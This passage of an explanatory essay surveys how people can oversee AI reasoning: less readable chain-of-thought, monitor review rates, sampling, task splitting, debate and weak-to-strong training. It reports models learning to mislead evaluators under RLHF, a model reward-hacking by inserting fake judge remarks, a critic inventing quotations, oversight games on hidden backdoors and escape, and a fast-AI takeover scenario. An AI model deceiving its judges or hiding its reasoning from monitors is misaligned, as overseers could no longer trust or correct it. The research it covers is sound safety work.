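This could make reasoning more efficient, but people can understand exploring several passages in parallel. They can do the same on paper by marking every square reachable in one step, then in two, and so on. It is also unclear how much models rely on these lists. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports chess experiments that support the view that what the model learned in training matters more than the lists, although it says researchers widely treat them as working notes that the model consults.

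Current models from the leading companies still write traces, though they may need them less. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's Astra used a technique that made it reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, identifies the technique as "recurrent depth". A network's layers transform the numbers one after another. With recurrent depth, the numbers go through some of the layers again before the model writes each fragment. A network of 100 layers that repeats 50 of them once would do 150 layers of work per fragment.

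OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this but replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of that of the 2023 model GPT-4. If so, Astra still needs a trace for long problems. A network of depth 100 would need at least 100 fragments for a calculation with 10,000 sequential steps, and doubling the depth would only cut that minimum to 50.

But a model can also learn to do more with the same depth. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working. The hardest problems it could solve this way would take strong students about 40 minutes, whereas the best earlier model could only solve problems that would take them about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves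 as models get better at predicting text, and with some changes to a network's design. Models will therefore probably do more of their reasoning without writing it down, even if no company adopts a method like Coconut.

Traces are still useful for now. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading them could be far more effective for spotting misbehaviour than looking only at a model's actions and final outputs. But OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's traces contain less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' traces did of theirs.

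### Training models to write readable solutions

In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that people could check. They used school mathematics problems and two models, a strong "prover" and a much weaker "verifier". The prover earned a reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its sneaky role for *wrong* solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, which made it harder to fool, and the prover trained against the improved verifier.

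Over several rounds, people with limited time also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only a machine as the reader. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people made nearly twice as many errors in judging its solutions as they had before. However, the model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained purely for correctness. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for sticking to one language, its traces became more readable and its performance fell only slightly.

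The prover-verifier study improved the solutions that people read. Since then, reasoning models have begun to write a long trace before the solution, and Jose found that the trace can be baffling even when the answer is clear. Some researchers have therefore started to measure how readable the trace is. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a trace's length, how often it repeats itself or changes direction, and whether a weaker model can take over a half-written trace and finish the problem. The last measure comes closest to testing whether a reader can follow the argument, because the weaker model has to continue the reasoning and not just approve it. But it still tests a machine's understanding, and language models have been poor judges of which explanations help people.

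### Persuasive wrong answers

The sneaky prover also shows how training for readable answers can go wrong. As it learned to fool the verifier, people became worse at judging its solutions. A solution that reads smoothly may still contain a mistake where readers don't look.

A model can learn to mislead people without being deliberately trained to do so. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied the common practice of training models on human approval. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge either an answer to a question about a long text or a short computer program. After the training, they accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models had become no better at the tasks, but they had become better at making their answers look right, for example by quoting evidence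 selectively.

Explanations can have this effect even if nobody has trained the system to persuade. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that people who saw an AI system's reasons were more likely to accept its recommendation, whether or not it was correct. In a 2023 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, people checked factual claims faster with a language model's explanations than with a search engine, and just as accurately, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing them a case for each side, much as in a debate between models, helped.

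The people in these studies could have found most of the mistakes with more time. The results therefore reflect haste and trust rather than a limit of the human mind.

### What can interpretability recover?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes by examining the numbers inside it. In Anthropic's study of addition, they found the two parts of the network's method and could see how changing one part affected the answer. In the same work, however, they got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words, far shorter than a 50,000-word trace, could take hours to analyse.

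Looking for one particular thing is easier. A probe is a small program that learns to predict some fact, such as the final answer, from a network's internal numbers. Baherwani and colleagues cite work in which probes could predict a model's answer long before its trace revealed it, which suggests that some of the rest of the trace did not contribute to the answer. But a probe finds only what researchers have trained it to find, and finding information in a network doesn't show that the model uses it.

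Researchers can test whether a model uses particular internal numbers by copying them from one run into another and seeing whether the answer changes. Baherwani and colleagues did this with two filler texts, one of which had helped a model much more than the other. Copying the more helpful filler's numbers in roughly the first 30 of the network's 94 layers recovered over 90% of the difference. So they know roughly where the benefit arises, but not what calculation produces it.

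Pierucci and colleagues describe newer methods that try to put a model's internal numbers into words. A natural language autoencoder has one part that turns a set of these numbers into a written description and another that tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description kept most of the information. A person might still not understand it, since the two parts could end up using a code that people can't read. Another method looks for internal patterns that make particular words more likely later in the text. It finds what the model could put into words, which is only part of what the model computes. These methods can't yet show whether the rest includes concepts that people don't have.

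### Shorthand or thought beyond human understanding?

Today's odd traces look much more like a private shorthand than like thought beyond human understanding. Some of the strange words, such as "craft", have regular uses that people can learn from examples. A reader who knows both languages can follow a trace that mixes them, and bilingual people mix languages too. Sullivan and Koller also mention experiments in which language models compressed ordinary text into a form that people couldn't read but models could, with nearly all of the content intact. The compressed text contained nothing that wasn't in the readable original.

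Some odd passages may be filler, or leftovers from training that do nothing, rather than shorthand. To tell these apart, researchers could replace an odd passage with a plain-English translation and let the model continue. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did something similar with readable traces, and found that rewording them made little difference to accuracy. If translating an odd passage also made little difference, the passage would have been shorthand. But if an equally long string of random words worked just as well, the passage's wording would have meant nothing.

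A passage that the model needed and that nobody could replace would be interesting. But the translator might have misread it, so researchers would have to try many translations before suspecting that it contained an idea people lack.

The computation a model doesn't write out is a better place to look for ideas humans cannot follow, because it doesn't have to be expressed in words. So far, though, the methods researchers have decoded there are unfamiliar but understandable. For example, a model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its exact last digit. Few people add this way, but the method is easy to learn. However, researchers have mostly decoded the simplest cases, which people were most likely to understand anyway.

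## How can people oversee reasoning they could follow but cannot keep up with?

If an AI system reasons in steps that people can learn to follow, an overseer can judge any one of them, but there may be far too many to read. Companies already face this problem with agents, AI systems that independently carry out tasks such as editing and running code. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of those. Because the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, people review at most about one in a million of all transcripts. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding runs are sent for review.

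If a person needs ten minutes per transcript, reading everything that Anthropic's monitors flag would take about 420 full-time reviewers, whom a large company could afford to employ. Reading everything the agents do would take 200,000 to 400,000. So overseers have to make the system wait, check only a sample, divide the work cleverly or let other AI systems check first.

### Making the system wait

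*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that agents pause for a person before high-stakes or irreversible actions, or when they need to know what the user wants, and do routine work on their own. Pausing more often can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) imagines one reviewer who gets five requests and reads each carefully, and another who gets 300 and by the end just clicks "approve", so a harmful action late in the list would get through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same "approval fatigue" among people who use agents now.

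In an eight-hour day, a person can review at most 96 decisions at five minutes each, so someone has to choose in advance which decisions get reviewed. That choice is hard when harm builds up gradually. For example, an agent allowed to change one file without asking could rewrite a whole program one file at a time.

Faster systems also lose more working time when they have to wait for human review. In one hour, a system that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person could do as much thinking as a person could in nearly 14 months of nonstop work. A company with competitors will be tempted to shorten the review.

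Some people would limit the amount of work instead. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes a software project that automatically rejects proposed changes from anyone not already trusted, and sometimes stops accepting changes entirely. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and wants governments to outlaw large swarms. By that estimate, the 10,000 or so agents OpenAI set to work on one mathematics problem would have needed over 1,000 human supervisors. But ten is a guess, and the right number must depend on how fast the agents work and how much harm they could do.

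### Checking a random sample

If 1% of a system's outputs are faulty and a reviewer checks 300 at random, the chance that all 300 are good is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The reviewer therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. This is true whether the system has produced 100,000 outputs or ten million, so sampling is well suited to fast systems.

Rarer faults take more checks. If one output in 10,000 is faulty, the reviewer needs to check about 30,000 outputs to have the same 95% chance of finding at least one fault. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If they notice only half the faults, their chance with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

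The sample must also come from all of the system's work. If a system misbehaves on one day in a hundred, 300 outputs from a single day will probably all look fine. Anthropic's reviewers choose from transcripts that its monitors have flagged, which should be a good way to find familiar kinds of problems. But they can't find problems this way if the monitors never flag them, so it would make sense to also review a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

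Checking a random sample works well when a few faults do little damage. *QUEST* (2026) used AI-written tasks to train agents that search for information and write reports. People audited 100 random tasks with definite answers and found four faults, such as a question that left out a condition its marking scheme required. This suggests a true fault rate of roughly 1% to 10%. A model can probably still learn from data with that many faults.

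One bad step can ruin a long argument, and random checks can easily miss it. If one step in a 100,000-step argument is fatal, a reviewer who checks 1,000 steps at random has only a 1% chance of finding it, and would have to check 95,000 for a 95% chance. Computer scientists can encode some proofs so that a few random checks are enough, but ordinary arguments don't come in that form. If a program could narrow the search to 2,000 suspicious steps that included the fatal one, checking 1,000 of those at random would give the reviewer a 50% chance of finding it.

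### Dividing the work among people

A team can read more than one person can and cover more subjects than any one member knows. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts who can't identify the right answer but can rule out a wrong one.

For example, suppose an AI system answers medical questions by choosing one of four diagnoses. If one of them is a heart condition, a heart specialist may be able to rule it out without knowing which of the others is correct. Specialists can use such partial answers to estimate the system's accuracy. Suppose they rule out one wrong answer per question, chosen at random, and the system picked that answer 10% of the time. Each question has three wrong answers, so the system is probably wrong on about 30% of the questions.

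In factored cognition, people or programs repeatedly split a task until each part is easy to judge for someone who sees only that part. They then combine these judgements into a judgement of the whole task. If this worked for every task, people could oversee an argument of any length.

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested the idea with film reviews. An expert read a whole review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, each backed by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The group accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

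Judges who saw only the main claims did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. It was right about 69% of the claims, whereas rejecting everything would have been right about 51%. However, Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results. Under two other rules Ought reported, only 60% of the accepted claims were true.

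Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One reviewer had called a film's activists "kids" and "brats", and an expert used this to support the false claim that they were in high school. The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but the clues were spread through the review, and no short quotation could correct the impression. Judges also often failed to notice when a step lacked evidence it needed.

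OpenAI tried a larger version with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained it to summarise short sections of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. The people judging the summaries compared each one only with the text the model had been given for it, so they didn't have to read the books, which averaged over 100,000 words. Reading whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

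To test the result, people who had read the books in full wrote their own summaries and rated both these and the model's. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, but on average its summaries were much worse than the human ones. Small errors in the early summaries added up. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand in a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported that he had proposed marriage. Wu and colleagues also point out that a slow build-up of resentment might be too faint in any one chapter to appear in that chapter's summary, even if it is a main theme of the book.

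Models have improved a lot since then, but some of these errors came from the splitting rather than the model. Even a clever reader who sees only one page of a detective story can't tell which detail will matter.

Splitting works extremely well when each part stands alone. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong will typically fail after about 100. The researchers asked for one move at a time, showed the model only what it needed for that move, and repeated the question until one answer led by a set number of votes.

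Suppose the model is right 99% of the time and there is only one tempting wrong answer. The wrong answer then gets four votes ahead first about once in 96 million (99⁴) attempts. That gives about a 99% chance of completing all the moves without an error, which the team's system did. But the researchers had told it what counted as a step, and anyone can judge a move in this puzzle without knowing the rest of the solution. Few arguments about whether an AI system is safe divide into steps that people can judge separately.

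### Letting AI systems check first

AI systems read fast enough to review all of the reasoning, so the leading companies already use them for first checks. The main danger is that different checkers miss the same faults. Three checkers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 0.1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same ones.

Some evidence suggests that current models do overlap. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human had raised, so they were useful additions. But AI reviewers overlapped with each other by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for human reviewers. A panel of AI reviewers may therefore be much less diverse than it looks.

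*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a related problem about combining evidence when AI agents research whether the next AI system is safe. Suppose ten studies find no sign of danger, and each had a 50% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss a dangerous system is about one in 1,000. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that hides the danger, the chance that all ten would miss it is at least one in ten. Reviewers could approve each study separately and still be far too confident that the system is safe.

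Training can make errors harder to catch. If developers reward agents for research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues don't show how often this would happen, but models trained on human approval have already learned to make wrong answers more persuasive.

AI checks are most useful for showing people where to look. People can test the checker by planting known faults and examining a random sample of the reasoning it has passed.

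### What happened when one company doubled its output

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems and deal with anomalies, which assumes that they can keep up. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review becomes nominal when reviewers persistently have more material than they can handle. Most research on oversight is conceptual or uses artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes, so records from a real company are valuable.

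*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a medium-sized software company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests are proposed changes to code that colleagues normally review. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of completed pull requests within a year.

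Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
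| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages don't show how much the total number of pull requests grew. For every 100 at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number with a human comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful review than before. But the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. After completing an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to start fixing a bug than to start a new feature. This is encouraging, but developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem. A security flaw could stay hidden for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never need reversing.

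The researchers estimated AI's effect on output by comparing how each developer's output changed after they began using AI with how output changed over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This comparison suggests that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5, and it can't explain the rest of the rise. Even that figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start. The researchers had no comparison group for the changes in review. Those changes show what one company did when it was keen on AI and put no limit on spending. Other companies might have hired more reviewers or accepted a slower pace.

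### Could speed alone cause a catastrophe?

Bad code usually stays unchanged until someone fixes it, but a fast system with aims of its own might act before anyone can correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argue on the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, that AI may need to be far better than people in only one or two respects to gain a decisive advantage. Machines could think thousands of times faster, never sleep, copy themselves and share what each copy learns. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no better than those of the people they conquered.

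The comparison shows that one group can overpower another without thinking in ways the other couldn't follow. But besides planning and technology, the conquistadors had the help of many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large share of their opponents. An AI system would also need help from people, or machines it could control, to do much in the physical world.

Speed alone gives a system no reason to harm anyone, so the argument that fast systems are dangerous also needs the premise that developers might build one whose aims conflict with ours and fail to notice in time. Speed makes it more likely that they would notice too late. If a system can do years of thinking overnight and can act through computers alone, for example by breaking into other systems and copying itself there, its overseer might understand the whole plan the next morning, too late to stop it.

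### Do experiments, factories and institutions set the pace?

Many plans have to wait for the physical world, however fast the planner thinks. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that thinking 1,000 times faster wouldn't produce technology 1,000 times faster. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip takes an hour and 12 minutes.

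They reply that fast thinkers would work on whatever was slowing them down. They could run many tests at once, replace slow tests with quicker ones, or find the answer in existing data. For example, Einstein's theory of general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested the theory during the eclipse of 1919. This was possible because astronomers had spent decades recording Mercury's position. There might be no such records of how a new drug affects people over ten years.

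The other main example, the Human Genome Project, supports both sides. It took 13 years instead of the planned 15, a modest improvement for a project full of clever people. But researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after improving their methods and equipment. Faster thinking might have brought those improvements much sooner.

Factories are another source of delay. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* objects to the idea of robot factories that quickly copy themselves across a desert, because making more of one advanced product also requires making more of every component, mining and moving the materials, and getting plans approved. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that almost nobody has calculated how long particular technologies would take, even with vast numbers of expert AI workers. It identifies one public attempt, by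 Damon Binder, who estimated that a simple solar power system built by plentiful robots could double in size within weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, it would grow about 8,000-fold in a year. But the estimate assumes the robots already exist, so factories may delay the start of such growth much more than its later stages.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks institutions will also slow AI's impact. AI as Normal Technology, his project with Sayash Kapoor, holds that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives companies and governments many chances to intervene. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he says AI systems will have to learn many jobs inside real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences. He expects their effects to spread over decades.

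The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra replies that this describes how long the last organisation will take to adopt AI, while the danger depends on the first place where something goes badly wrong. Criminals don't wait for regulators, and AI companies can use their own systems to develop better ones whether or not hospitals and law firms have adopted AI. This seems right, so slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection from what happens inside an AI company.

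Narayanan told Cotra that he would change his mind substantially if AI companies were giving their systems broad authority, such as leading teams and spending large sums. The figures on review at Anthropic and OpenAI don't show authority that broad, but they show that AI systems now do most of the checking there. Laboratories, factories and government offices can still make a fast system wait, but this gives people time to stop it only if they examine its requests themselves instead of letting another AI system approve them.

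## How can people oversee reasoning they cannot follow?

Reviewers who couldn't follow a system's reasoning even with unlimited time may still be able to check its results. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and a weak checker can sometimes catch a much stronger reasoner in a lie. This works best for questions with exact answers and less well for judging whether a system's plan would be good for people, which is what overseers most need to know.

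### Certificates

At a meeting in 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 by hand on a blackboard. He then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same number, and sat down without having said a word. Finding the two factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone in the audience could check them in minutes without knowing how he had found them or whether he was honest.

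The factors are a certificate, extra material that lets someone check a result without following how it was found. Many other claims have certificates too. A timetable without clashes proves that such a timetable is possible, and a password that opens an account proves that it is the right one. A formal proof is the most general kind of certificate, since it can certify any provable statement.

Certifying that something *doesn't* exist is often harder. If a machine reports that a large school can't have a timetable without clashes, there may be no short proof. The proof might have to rule out so many cases that no computer could store it.

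### Questioning a stronger reasoner

In the 1980s, computer scientists found that a checker who asks questions can verify some claims that have no known short written proof. In these interactive proofs, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker checker, who can use randomness.

The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, but they aren't isomorphic because the ring is all in one piece. When graphs have thousands of points, a person may not be able to spot any difference between them.

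If two graphs *are* isomorphic, the relabelling is a certificate. If the prover says they aren't, the checker can test the claim in two messages:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, relabels its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover replies with which graph it came from.

If the graphs are different, the scrambled copy matches only one of them, and a strong enough prover can always tell which. If the prover is lying and the graphs are isomorphic, a scrambled copy of one could equally have come from the other. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can then only guess, and will be wrong half the time. As long as the checker uses a new secret coin toss each time, the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million.

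A blind tasting works the same way. Someone with no sense of taste can test whether a friend can tell two wines apart. If the friend passes, the tester is almost certain that the wines differ but has no idea how. The checker likewise doesn't learn why the graphs differ.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that interactive proofs can do far more than this. They let a weak checker verify any answer that a computer could find with a moderate amount of memory, even if finding it would take an astronomically long time (a result written IP = PSPACE). For example, the checker could verify that the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. In principle, a machine could convince a player that a position is won without giving a plan or a list of variations.

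The method turns the claim into one about polynomials and tests it at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points. If the prover gives a false polynomial and the checker tests it at a random whole number from one to a million, the checker has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing the error.

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of 1992 shows that any formal proof can be rewritten, at somewhat greater length, so that a checker needs to read only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. If the claim being proved is false, the checker will find a fault at least half the time, and can repeat the test to become more certain. This works because the rewriting spreads any error across the whole text instead of leaving it in a single step.

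However, these methods apply only to claims in exact mathematical form, and few people would know how to put a claim like "this policy is wise" in that form.

### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version for ordinary questions, with a human judge in place of the checker. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and each earns a reward only if the judge picks its side. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

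One of its examples is counting the primes below a million, of which there are 78,498. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 78,500. Her opponent, Bob, asks how many are in each half of the range. If Alice's two numbers add up to 78,500, at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. After about 20 halvings, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch a false claim about a million numbers with about 20 additions and one primality test.

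In theory, the judge of a debate needs very little time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies debates in which Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, so the judge has to check only that step. For a computation with a billion simple logical steps, the judge would read about 33 bits, 30 of which give the location of the disputed step.

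This assumes that Bob can find the mistake. In the original proposal, an honest debater might have needed to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that requirement, but its debaters have to write out the entire argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce even if the AI's own version is short.

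### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

After tests with human debaters and judges, Beth Barnes described a more serious problem in the 2020 post *Debate Update*. A dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knows it must be there. Barnes called these obfuscated arguments.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. One of the ten claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. He picks one at random, and nine times out of ten he picks a true claim and loses. In this case Bob could show the judge the fast test instead. With a messier question, he may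 have only a well-founded suspicion that something is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice still divides her claim into parts, but Bob only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then choose a part and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part, and eventually a person judges a small claim directly.

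In the example, Bob gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the range she picks will contain no factor nine times out of ten. Bob's estimate is right on average, and Alice gains almost nothing from her obfuscated argument.

The guarantee for honest debaters depends on two main assumptions:

- **Alice can answer every part of her own argument.** She can't rely on claims that she has no way to settle.
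- **The argument is stable.** Small doubts about the parts must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the argument is fairly stable. An argument with 100 steps that all have to be right is much less stable, because a 1% doubt about each step could, in the worst case, mean that one of them is certainly wrong. The debate rejects a true conclusion if Alice has only an unstable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, since the method can't distinguish such an argument from a false one.

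The method may also require a lot of extra work from Bob. The theorem's bound on that work includes a factor of 64 if Alice divides each claim into two parts, and about a billion if she divides it into ten. The first version of the theorem contained an error, which three later co-authors found and fixed.

All these forms of debate end with a small claim that a person can judge. They can therefore help when people can follow each part of an argument but not the whole. If one part required a concept nobody could learn, the judge would have no good way to decide who was right.

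### How well do weak judges do?

In most early experiments where debate helped, the debaters had information that the judges lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues found less consistent gains on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. So part of the earlier benefit probably came from judges hearing quotations from the story, not from better judgement.

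Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues to a judge for an answer that may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as that judge. In earlier studies, judges did worse with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

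Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models play four games in which a weaker overseer tries to stop or catch a stronger opponent. They rated each model's general ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another normally wins about ten games out of eleven. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap.

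| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These figures already account for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model helps make a slightly stronger one trustworthy. Every step in the chain has to succeed, so if each of five steps succeeded 90% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only 59% of the time. The figure for debate is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing between two sides would be right 50% of the time. More encouragingly, better judges did better in debate, while more capable debaters were no more persuasive. However, the games are simple stand-ins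 for real oversight, and the models are now old.

Experiments in 2026 have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 human judges. Judges in the debate group chose between two statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in the consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return to average, and 57.6% is still a poor score. When groups of judges voted, with confident judges' votes counting more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

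Weaker AI models benefited less reliably as judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. In its experiments, one model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem and another criticised it. This improved the judge's score on a measure of accuracy by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no real difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticisms instead of summarising them. A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

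The most relevant experiment for building future systems used debate during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to trick the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if they came from the judge or a critic.

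The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic argued against each solution. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the true answers. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because, outside mathematics, developers often couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall.

But in early runs, the critic learned to trick the judge too, by writing at such length that it won almost every time. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain subtle mistakes. When they made the judge weaker, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will lead to such tricks unless developers restrict the debaters.

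*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that, as of October 2026, there was no known documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in its products.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

A weak overseer might not have to judge every answer correctly if the stronger system can infer what the overseer meant to teach. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training strong models on weak models' answers, including the mistakes.

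They measured how much of the gap between the two models this training recovered. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 90% after training on the true answers. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak teacher's answers, it has recovered half the gap. With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident, even where it disagreed with its teacher. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

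A student can beat its teacher in this way because it has already learned a great deal from text. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the weak teacher mainly draws out concepts the strong student already has. The main reason for caution is that GPT-4 had already read millions of examples of people doing the tasks well, but no one has written examples of superhuman work. A future system may also be very good at predicting human mistakes and could learn to reproduce them instead of ignoring them.

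In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days on this problem with a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five days, which cost about $18,000, and recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But the method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system.

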